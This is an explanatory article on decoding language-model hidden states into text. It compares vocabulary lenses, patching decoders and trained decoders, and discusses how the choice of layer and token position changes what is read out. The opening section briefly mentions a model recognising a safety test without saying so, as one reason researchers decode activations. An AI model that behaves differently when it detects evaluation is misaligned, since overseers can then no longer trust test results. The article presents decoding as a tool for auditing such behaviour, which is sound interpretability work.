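# Decoding language model activations into text: how the layer and the token position change the result

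## Hidden states, layers and token positions: what is being decoded

A large language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, that people cannot read directly. Activation decoding converts such a list into words. It is a branch of interpretability research, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it to find out, for instance, what a model has inferred about its user, or whether it has recognised a safety test as a test without saying so in its answer. They must choose which layer of the model and which position in the text to decode, and changing either can produce quite different words, even for the same model and text.

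### How a transformer produces hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models are decoder-only transformers (the name is unrelated to decoding activations). Much later interpretability work relies on the account of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores at the final position determine which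 token is likely to come next.

The hidden state h(ℓ, i) is the vector that the model holds for the token at position i after layer ℓ. Layer 0 is the embedding itself. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. Both of its parts add something to it:

h(ℓ, i) = h(ℓ−1, i) + attention(ℓ, i) + MLP(ℓ, i)

The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension it has. A hidden state therefore mixes many contributions, and there is little reason to expect any single number in it to represent a concept.

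Causal attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at position t depends only on tokens 1 to t, as Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) note in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. For example, suppose two sentences both begin "The bank", but one is about a river and the other is about interest rates. The hidden state at "bank" is the same vector in both sentences at every layer, because the words that distinguish the two senses come later. A decoder can only guess from that state which sense is meant. The difference first appears in the states of later tokens.

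Any information a state holds about later text is a prediction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) decoded the state at the line break after the first line of a rhyming couplet. The decoded text referred to a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit".

The same limit applies within words. If a tokenizer splits "corkscrew" into pieces, only the state at the last piece can reflect the whole word. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), which tries to predict hidden states from brain recordings, therefore represents each word by the state at its last piece. At layer 0, even this state reflects only the last piece, because attention has not yet been applied.

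Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often compare their layers by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total. Layer 20 has a relative depth of 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, and 0.42 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. This comparison can mislead. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), twelve models joined word pieces into words mostly within the first 6 to 30% of their layers, and the exact depth varied with how a model encodes token order, not with its size. Two models at a relative depth of 0.2 may therefore be at different points in this process.

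### Three families of decoder

A vocabulary lens takes one hidden state and scores every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the top few. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate state and needs no training. The tuned lens first passes the state through a correction that researchers fit separately for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models. It scores each token by how strongly a state disposes the model to produce it now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. Computing that average requires data and computation, but no training on examples of correct readouts. In their basic form, all these lenses output a list of single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no entry of its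 own.

A patching decoder takes a hidden state from one run of a model and inserts it into another run, at a placeholder in a prompt designed to make the model repeat, complete or describe whatever is there. The output is ordinary text of any length, and the method needs no training. The drawback is that the model has to interpret a vector in a place where it would not normally occur.

Trained decoders are language models further trained to take hidden states as input. An activation oracle, introduced by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) in *Activation Oracles*, receives one or more states with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" and returns an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, receives a single state without a question and returns a description of a few short paragraphs. A second model is trained alongside it to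 reconstruct the state from the description. An oracle's answer to a question about a Russian-speaking user may be a guess based on the question, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence about the state.

### A common notation

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a notation for patching that also describes the other families. One part identifies the state being inspected, and the rest specifies what happens to it.

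| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S | source prompt | the text that the inspected model M processes |
| ℓ | source layer | the layer after which the researcher takes the state |
| i | source position | the token at which the researcher takes the state |
| T | target prompt | the text that the decoding model M* processes |
| i* | target position | the placeholder token in the target prompt |
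| ℓ* | insertion layer | the layer of M* at which the state goes in |
| f | mapping function | a transformation of the state on the way, often none |

While M* processes T, the researcher replaces its hidden state at layer ℓ* and position i* with f(h(ℓ, i)), then lets the computation continue. M and M* may be the same model.

Suppose the source prompt mentions Japan, and the state from "Japan" replaces X in the target prompt "The capital of X is". If the model continues with "Tokyo", either the state already contained the capital, or it contained only the country and the layers after the insertion retrieved the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after patching can add information that the state did not hold. Changing the prompt does prevent those layers from getting any more information from the rest of the source prompt.

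The decoded text depends heavily on how many layers remain after the insertion. A vocabulary lens corresponds to insertion at the last layer, where only the unembedding remains, so it can add little. Activation oracles receive their states after the second layer and NLAs receive them in place of a token embedding, so in both cases the states still pass through nearly all the layers of a language model. The source layer and the insertion layer are separate variables, although some methods tie them together. In Future Lens, an earlier method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues restate in their terms, the two are always equal. A sweep over layers with such a method changes both the state and the amount of computation left to interpret it, so either could cause a difference between layers.

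### The three-stage hypothesis

Researchers commonly expect early states to hold lexical content (which word or word piece is at a position), middle states to hold the meaning of the passage, and late states to hold the next token. They rely on this expectation when choosing which layer to decode. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, for example, used layer 20 of 32 because the final layer "presumably" represents the next token to a larger degree.

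The best-known source for dividing the layers into stages is *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), in which Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which are small and old by present standards. Predictions collapsed without the first layer, but interventions elsewhere left 72 to 95% of prediction accuracy intact. From this and other measurements they proposed four stages: assembling tokens into words and names, building features from context, converting these features into candidate predictions, and sharpening the final prediction. The familiar three-stage version merges the last two. They added that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that a particular kind of token may follow a different course. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers of the much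 larger Claude models into three bands, "sensory", "workspace" and "motor", with borders about a third of the way through and shortly before the output.

It is best to treat the picture as a hypothesis, since each stage implies results that an experiment could fail to produce.

If early layers deal with words, a decoder should recover the current token from an early state, but little about the topic of the passage. At the last piece of a split word, it should soon recover the whole word. The idea that early layers join word pieces is called "detokenization", and *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces it to work from 2022. Other researchers later tested it by patching, to see whether the original word can be recovered from one intermediate state. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* reports that this process is concentrated in the first 6 to 30% of layers, which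 fits the prediction well.

For the middle layers, the hypothesis predicts that decoding will produce words found in neither the prompt nor the model's output, and that the same concept will persist over neighbouring tokens, since the meaning of a passage changes more slowly than its words. It also predicts poor guesses of the next token, and Lad and colleagues did find very little progress towards the final prediction in their second stage. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) complicates the hypothesis. It reports that simple classifiers trained to identify the input token from its hidden state at each layer did not steadily improve or worsen with depth, and it warns against treating depth as "a smooth lexical to semantic progression". Lexical content may become harder to read in the middle layers and easier again afterwards, which the simple version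 of the hypothesis does not allow for.

In the late layers, the decoded word should increasingly be the token the model is about to produce. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) provides one way to test this, which is to find the layer after which the model's final choice stays in the top ranks of a tuned-lens readout. The paper measures parts of speech separately because the researchers suspected that easily predicted kinds of token settle in earlier layers. To the extent that they do, the late stage begins at different layers for different positions.

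### Why every study selects

Testing these predictions at every layer and token position is impractical. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 hidden states, not counting embeddings. An NLA generates about 500 tokens of description per state, so describing all of them would take about 18 million tokens. Each NLA works only on the layer it was trained on, so covering every layer would also take 36 NLAs.

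Decoding only one layer of the same prompt still yields half a million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA over every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, and such transcripts are common in safety audits. In one experiment they sampled 50 random tokens from each response. Vocabulary lenses need much less compute, but somebody still has to look at the results. Published findings about "what the model represents" therefore usually concern one or a few layers and a small sample of positions. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on states from 25, 50 and 75% of the model's depth, but used only the 50% depth in their main evaluations.

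### Present, readable, used

Running a decoder across layers or token positions produces a curve of how often it finds some piece of information. A reader could draw three conclusions from this curve, and each needs different evidence: that only some states contain the information, that this decoder reads some states better than others, or that the model uses the information at certain layers or positions.

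In principle, the hidden state at the last token identifies the entire prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard training conditions, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same last-token state. They also compared billions of pairs of states in six models and found no collisions. Recovering the prompt in practice is harder. Słowikowski and Majewski used a larger search to raise the share of ten-token prompts they recovered exactly from GPT-2 states from 66.9% to 97.5%, which took 27.5 seconds per token. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues is far faster, but both methods need the model's weights and the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues left efficient recovery from a single state as an open problem.

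Given this result, showing that a hidden state contains some information establishes little about what the model has computed. After "17 × 23 =", even an early-layer state may determine both numbers, and hence the answer 391, before the model has multiplied them. A powerful decoder could reconstruct the question from that state (text inversion) and do the multiplication itself. A correct answer from the decoder therefore doesn't establish the more interesting claim that the model has computed the answer and stored it.

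In roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers, J-lens readouts are noisy and make little sense. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives two possible explanations: early states may hold no content of the relevant kind, or the lens may be unable to resolve content that is there. In a test that did not use the lens, the researchers fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions and measured, at each layer, whether the resulting state lay between the states for the two pure names or close to one of them. In early layers the state moved smoothly with the blend, but from about the layer where coherent readouts begin, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. The states themselves therefore seem to change at that depth, though the test cannot exclude that earlier layers hold content that the lens misses.

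Only an intervention can show whether the model uses what a decoder finds. When the same researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from the states across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that require two steps of silent reasoning but barely fell on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* suggests that the wording of the input can also keep affecting a model at depths where a simple decoder has more trouble detecting it. The middle layers where classifiers had more trouble identifying the input token also had the highest rates of lexical failure on two test sets.

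## Vocabulary lenses: which words each layer yields

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all apply the unembedding to a hidden state, and they differ only in what they do to the state beforehand. That step affects how early in the model readable words appear and what kind of words they are.

### Three formulas

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the least. It applies the normalization that the model itself uses before its output, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and then the unembedding matrix W_U:

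softmax(W_U · norm(h(ℓ, i)))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities and leaves their order unchanged. The result is what the model would predict if it stopped after layer ℓ. This only works if layer ℓ uses the same directions for the same tokens as the last layer. Late layers come close, because little is added to the residual stream between them and the output, but early layers may not.

To correct for this, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, kept the model fixed and trained an affine map for each layer:

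softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ · h(ℓ, i) + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ can rotate and stretch the state, and the vector b_ℓ shifts every state from that layer by the same amount. Training brings the readout closer to the model's final output, so the tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from the state at that layer. Belrose and colleagues found it more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

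The J-lens also uses one matrix per layer, but computes it from the model's derivatives instead of training it to predict anything:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h(ℓ, i))), where J_ℓ = average of ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here L is the last layer. The average is taken over a thousand 128-token passages, every position t in each passage, and every position t′ from t onwards. Each derivative is a Jacobian matrix that describes how a tiny change to the state at t would change the final state at t′. Averaging removes most of what is specific to one passage and leaves the model's general tendency to produce a token now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

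The later positions are important. Neel Nanda, who reviewed the J-lens at Anthropic's request, points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that versions of it using just the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens.

A toy example with two-dimensional states shows how the map can change which word ranks first. The hidden state is (1, 2), and the unembedding represents "Paris" by the direction (1, 0) and "city" by (0, 1). Ignoring normalization, a token's score is the inner product of its direction with the state. Direct projection gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "city" a score of 2, so "city" ranks first. If this layer stores the two quantities in the opposite order from the last layer, a map that swaps the coordinates converts the same hidden state to (2, 1) before projection, and "Paris" ranks first.

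A constant vector can also mislead by putting the same word first for different states. Adding (3, 0) to the original state gives (4, 2), which puts "Paris" first, but adding it to (0, 2) or (2, 4) would also put "Paris" first. The readout would then reveal very little about the state.

### Next-token estimates in older models

In 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared how well several decoders recover a model's next-token prediction from its earlier layers. They used LLaMA2 (13 billion parameters), Vicuna (13 billion), GPT-J (6 billion) and Pythia (12 billion), all of which are now old models. They mainly measured how often a decoder's top token matched the full model's top token.

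One experiment compared the logit lens, a tuned lens fitted by linear regression to the final state, and a patching decoder. The patching decoder inserts the hidden state at the end of a prompt of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. This pattern is meant to make the model name whatever token the state suggests.

All the methods did poorly in the first 10 layers, where the tuned lens was slightly ahead and the token-identity prompt did about as well as the logit lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had expected poor results there, because the early layers are still combining each token with its context. From layer 10 on, the token-identity prompt beat both lenses in all four models, with its largest gain, up to 98%, in layers 18 to 22.

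These curves can't establish the layer at which a model's prediction is fixed, because in the middle layers the same states gave much better estimates with one decoder than with another. Some of the token-identity prompt's advantage may also come from computation after the insertion, which the lenses skip. Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models, since layer 10 is a quarter of the way through LLaMA2 13B, which has 40 layers, but more than a third of the way through GPT-J, which has 28.

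### Why late layers favour the next token

Pre-training rewards a language model only for the probability it gives to the actual next token at each position. The state after the last layer can only help predict that token, because no attention remains to carry its content to other positions. A state a few layers earlier can still pass information to later positions, but those positions have few layers left in which to use it. A middle-layer state can both help predict the next token and inform later positions. Training should therefore push late states towards the next token, even if earlier states at the same position held much more information.

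Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that patching recovered facts about a named thing less well from late layers than from early ones, which they attributed to the training objective. They cited a supporting result from Hernandez and colleagues, whose linear decoder for such facts did not get worse in the late layers when the fact was itself the next token.

The bias toward next-token words comes from the model's hidden states, but a lens can add to it. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output at every layer, even layers that are still computing something else.

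### The workspace band in Claude models

Gurnee and colleagues tested all three lenses on Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model.

To answer one prompt, the model must identify Mars, which the prompt doesn't name, and then give its color. The J-lens yields "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens yields "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it yields fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears lower in its list at some layers, but a reader who saw only the top token would conclude that the model had the answer before it identified the planet.

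Nanda attributes the difference to what each method approximates. Regression learns what usually accompanies a state by the time it reaches the last layer, including anything later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation, so its readout should stay closer to what the state contains at the current layer.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix A_ℓ does almost nothing in the first third of the model. There, the lens predicts the output better than the logit lens does only because of the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, like the (3, 0) in the toy case.

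| Layers (0–100) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | noise | output guesses that come from the constant | noise |
| 38–58 | mostly noise | eventual output | intermediate concepts begin to appear |
| 62–92 | intermediate concepts, increasingly like the J-lens | eventual output | intermediate concepts |
| last few | next token | next token | next token |

The best lens depends on the target. The tuned lens predicts the model's next token better than the others at every depth, and the J-lens is the worst of the three through most of the model. The order reverses when the target is an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens came first on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues built for this purpose. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of them, where the next token was just a full stop or a line break.

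To locate the band of layers with coherent readouts, Gurnee and colleagues first compared how each pair of layers arranges the J-lens directions for the vocabulary. The layers fell into three blocks, which match the "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" bands. Four further measurements changed at roughly the same depths:

- The J-lens almost never predicts the next token in the early layers, improves slowly through the middle and then improves steeply in the last few layers.
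- The scores are close to random noise in the first third. They then concentrate on a few tokens, and this concentration falls again near the end.
- The top token changes from one position to the next in the early layers, persists over neighbouring positions in the middle, and becomes local again at the end.
- The directions for different tokens occupy only a few dimensions early on, then spread out over most of the residual stream.

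From these results, they placed the workspace band between about layer 38 and layer 92. The persistence result is the most informative for the three-stage hypothesis because the hypothesis predicts it for the middle layers.

In another experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. At the word piece "ook" in "crookedly", the middle layers yielded words such as "fruit", "thinking" and "orange". In the last layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word. Over many trials of this kind, the target concept almost never appeared without the instruction, so the sentence alone doesn't explain the readout.

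The layer numbers given for the borders are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of the late border somewhat post hoc, and the next token sometimes appears inside the band too. They also note that sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are. The J-lens also reads only a small part of each state. A combination of the few most active J-lens directions never explained more than 10% of the variation in the states beyond what random directions did.

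Nanda and two co-workers built a J-lens for a much smaller open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found less tidy blocks, with a middle region that seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words but not those on poetry or arithmetic. This may be because they made mistakes in their set-up or because the model is weaker.

*J-Lens*, a replication attempt on the much older GPT-2, had worse results. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data and further tuning did not help. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have a workspace, so this result limits how far their findings extend but doesn't contradict what they found in Claude.

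### Phrases of several tokens, and bands in five open models

A list of single tokens can show "black" when the model is representing a black hole. Two extensions from Anthropic's work address this, but both require considerable computation. Template Lens computes a direction in advance for every phrase on a fixed list, while Oracle Lens trains additional models to generate phrases and reconstruct their directions.

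*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) proposes Concept Lens, a method that needs less compute. It first takes high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens and has the model complete each into a phrase, given the source prompt. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. Subtracting the usual average from the states in that sentence gives a direction for the phrase. Concept Lens converts this direction to the source layer and ranks the phrase alongside all single tokens by how well each matches the original state.

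The main example uses layer 24 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the answer is "event horizon". To answer, the model should first identify the object as a black hole, which the prompt doesn't mention. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth, while Concept Lens ranks "black hole" first.

Before testing the method, Gong and colleagues fixed a workspace band of layers for each of five models. They took the same kinds of measurement as Gurnee and colleagues, using ordinary text, and required several to agree so that one noisy curve could not determine a border. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the J-lens scores concentrate on a few tokens in very early layers, but the readouts do not yet persist across positions. Gong and colleagues left this early peak out of the band and suggest that such peaks can reflect just the current token.

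The table shows their bands and the percentage of 2,400 prompts on which each method ranked the unstated concept among the top ten in at least one layer of the band. The J-lens and R-lens columns give results for Concept Lens built on each of those lenses. The R-lens is a modified J-lens intended to read early layers better.

| Model | Layers | Band | Relative depth | J-lens | R-lens | Template Lens |
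|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4–29 | 0.13–0.91 | 44.3 | 61.9 | 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 6–44 | 0.13–0.92 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6–37 | 0.15–0.93 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64 | 8–59 | 0.13–0.92 | 23.1 | 40.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80 | 34–75 | 0.43–0.94 | 46.5 | 61.8 | 23.5 |
| Average | | | | 36.6 | 54.5 | 21.7 |

The upper borders are close to one another and to the 0.92 found for Claude, but the lower borders differ much more. The band begins an eighth of the way through the smaller Llama model and more than two fifths of the way through the larger one. Relative depth therefore seems a decent guide to where next-token readouts take over, but a poor guide to where concepts become readable. Some of the variation may also come from researchers' judgement, since Gong and colleagues drew a single long band for Qwen3.6-27B, where Nanda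 saw several.

A prompt counts as a success if the concept reaches the top ten at any layer in the band, so the success rates do not show which layer is best. Template Lens scores lower mostly because its list of 38,400 phrases contained only 25.7% of the target concepts. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to every method's candidates, Template Lens ranked it in the top ten on 67.5 to 80.8% of prompts, and Concept Lens with the J-lens did so on 80.2 to 98.8%.

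Concept Lens uses the source prompt to propose phrases, so it might also find a concept by inferring it from the text. The ranking step should prevent this from deciding the result, since it ignores the probability the model assigned to each phrase. To check, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted the state from a paired prompt about a different concept. The ranking moved towards that concept, so it does depend on the state.

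The wording of the source prompt can also matter a great deal. On a subset of prompts, the researchers kept the description and answer but rephrased the sentence as a question or an instruction that ended by asking for only the answer. With these wordings, Concept Lens with the J-lens found the concept in the top ten on at most 4.2% of prompts for Qwen3-14B, while Gemma-3-12B reached 56.3% with one of them. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-14B may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. If so, when the lens fails to find the concept within the band, the concept may be absent.

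### Whether early layers lack the content

The J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. The content may be missing there, or it may be represented in a basis (a choice of directions) that the lens doesn't translate correctly, as with the swapped coordinates in the toy case.

At these depths, the J-lens directions for different tokens occupy few dimensions, so the readout doesn't capture most of the directions in which early states can differ. If the J-lens fails to find a concept there, that is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

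The R-lens provides stronger evidence that some content is present. In *R-lens* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and Nanda argue that errors accumulate as the derivatives pass backwards from the last layer, which would make the J-lens least accurate in the earliest layers. They changed three rules in the backward calculation without changing the model's own computation. The new rules treat the normalization factor and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function as constants, and divide credit equally between the two branches that many MLPs multiply together. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of ready-made lenses, pairs the J-lens and R-lens on identical forward values, so any difference in their readouts must come from the decoder.

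On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appears at the token "sushi" in layer 2 with the R-lens, but not until layer 14 with the J-lens. At "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", "basketball" appears in layer 4 instead of layer 20. Some content never shows up with the J-lens. At "Verona", "Italy" ranks first around layer 5 with the R-lens but stays below rank 1,000 with the J-lens. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models. Blank and colleagues also removed the R-lens directions for the intermediate concepts from the first half of the layers. In most models, this reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. They conclude that it is "clearly false" that early layers lack verbalizable content.

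That conclusion is convincing for some content, but some examples support it better than others. "Japan", "basketball" and "Italy" are close associations of the word at the source position. The R-lens matrix for layer 2 summarizes what all the later layers tend to do with a state. If those layers regularly turn "sushi" into "Japan", the matrix may make the same association from a state that so far represents only "sushi". The misspelled word "aganst" provides clearer evidence, because the R-lens yields "against" in layer 4, and other experiments indicate that early layers join word pieces into known words. Many other early readouts are also lexical. For instance, the R-lens gives a Chinese token meaning "of color" after "color", and "fifth" after "fourth".

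The R-lens also helps beyond the early layers. It raised the success rate of Concept Lens by 15.3 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, where the band excludes the first 34 layers, and by 15.2 points in Gemma-3-12B, where the band starts at layer 6. A better readout from the R-lens therefore doesn't always mean that the early layers had hidden content.

The best evidence that the states really change is still the test with blended country names in Claude, in which the abrupt switch to one country began around layer 38. The test suggests that the model hasn't settled on one interpretation before then. Earlier states could still contain readable associations of each country, so the result is compatible with the R-lens yielding words from those layers.

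## Patching without training: names and facts from early to late layers

The R-lens readouts suggest that early layers already hold some words and their close associations, but a list of single tokens can't show whether a state stands for Wales, a royal title or a particular princess. A patching decoder can distinguish these because the model writes a description of the state it receives. The main experiments of this kind date from 2024 and used Vicuna, GPT-J and Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, so the layer numbers are not a guide to current models, although later studies have tested some of the same claims on newer ones.

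### Describing a name layer by layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to find the layer by which a model has combined the tokens of a multi-token name. Their source prompt was just the name, and they took the state at its last token, the only position that can attend to the whole name. The target prompt gave three examples of a subject with a short description, starting with "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ended with the placeholder "x", so that the model would describe the state patched in at "x".

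They did this for the first 10 of the 40 layers of Vicuna 13B, and always inserted a state at the same layer it came from. The names were the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a set of factual questions. They scored each output by comparing it with a short Wikipedia description using RougeL, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

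For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model described a country at layers 1 to 3. At layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. Only at layer 6 did it describe Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. Other names went through similar changes:

| Name | Model | Layer 1 | Layers in between | First layer with the right person |
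|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana, Princess of Wales | Vicuna 13B | country in the United Kingdom | country, then royal title (2–5) | 6 |
| Paris Hilton | Vicuna 13B | a type of pasta | hotel chain (2–4) | 5 |
| Queen Victoria | Vicuna 13B | Victoria's Secret | Victoria's Secret (2) | 3 |
| Will Smith | Vicuna 13B | Smithsonian museum | a rock band (2) | 3 |
| Will Smith | Pythia 12B | Smith & Wesson | none | 2 |
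| Alexander the Great | Pythia 12B | Great Britain | Wall Street crash (2–4) | 5 |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that the last token's state gradually takes in more distant parts of the name. The examples support this, but much of the content of the wrong descriptions along the way comes from the decoder. At layer 1 of "Will Smith", Vicuna's continuation began with "sonian". The inserted state came last in the prompt, so the model extended "Smith" to "Smithsonian" and then described the museum. The state probably held nothing about a museum. Similarly, the model added a "y" to "ton", the last piece of "Hilton", and called the result a type of pasta. At this depth the state seems to hold little besides the last token.

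The scores also depend on what the decoding model learned in training. Rare names scored much lower than popular ones, but a model that never learned who somebody is can't describe that person even from a perfect state. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, the descriptions generally improved for both rare and popular names, although the states were the same. A larger decoding model didn't help with Pythia, where the smaller one gave better descriptions.

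### Placeholder contamination

On average, similarity to the Wikipedia descriptions rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the fall comes from what they call placeholder contamination, rather than from a state losing the name soon after the model has assembled it.

Patching replaces the state at "x" only from the insertion layer onwards. In the layers below, that position still holds the model's ordinary states for the letter x, and every word the model generates afterwards can attend to them. Inserting a state at layer 10 leaves much more of the placeholder visible than inserting one at layer 2, which leaves very little. The first generated token is unaffected because the model predicts it from the patched position itself.

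Some of the outputs fit this explanation closely. From layer 7 onwards, the model wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept" instead of describing Paris Hilton. At layer 10, it described "James Bond" as a variable for the number of a film in the James Bond series, which mixes the placeholder with the name. But it described "Queen Victoria" correctly at every layer from 3 to 10. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not measure how common contamination is, or whether a different placeholder would reduce it.

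The source layer and the insertion layer moved together, so the falling half of the curve is poor evidence about the states. The rising half is better evidence, because the descriptions improved even though contamination should get worse with each layer.

### How word pieces become words

Other methods also find that early layers combine tokens into larger units. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied single words in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. They then used a simple classifier to separate words from nonwords based on the state at the last token. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Accuracy reached only 61% at the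 second-to-last token, so the classifier wasn't merely detecting tokens that often occur together.

Kaplan and colleagues next tried to recover the word itself. For words that normally form one token, they split the word artificially ("cats" into "ca" and "ts") or introduced a typo, and compared the last piece's state with the model's input embeddings. This works like a logit lens, but uses the input matrix instead of the unembedding because they wanted the current word, not the next one. Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with, so they patched the state into the input of the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and checked whether the model wrote the word.

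| Source word | Decoder | Best layers | Recovered at the best layers | Recovered at some layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token word, split artificially | logit lens on input embeddings | about 15 | over 80% | 93.2% |
| One-token word with a typo | logit lens on input embeddings | about 15 | about 40% | 66% |
| Word of several tokens | patching | 5–7 | 64% | 77.4% |

The two decoders work best almost ten layers apart in the same model. They were tested on different words, which may explain part of the gap, but they also have different conditions for success. The lens works only if the state resembles the word's embedding more than any other, while patching works as long as the model's own layers can turn the state back into the word. A researcher who used only the lens could easily conclude that words form in the middle of the model.

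Recovery by patching also declined after about layer 7. Contamination from the placeholder can't explain this decline, because Kaplan and colleagues inserted the states at the input, which replaces the placeholder completely. Patching never recovered 22.6% of the words. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the model's internal vocabulary doesn't include those words, though the decoder may have failed to read some that it does include.

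In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the three tokens before it and the one after it. A linear probe is a classifier that can only weigh and add the numbers in a hidden state. At the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words split into several tokens, the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers. There was no comparable drop at other positions, including the earlier tokens of a name.

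This complicates the idea that early layers hold lexical content, because what can be read depends on the unit being decoded and on the token position. At the end of a word, the word's pieces become harder to read while the whole word becomes easier to read. A state in the middle of a name keeps its token through many more layers. The "erasure" concerns only what a linear probe can read, and the pieces are probably still recoverable by some other means, since a last-token state in principle identifies the whole prompt.

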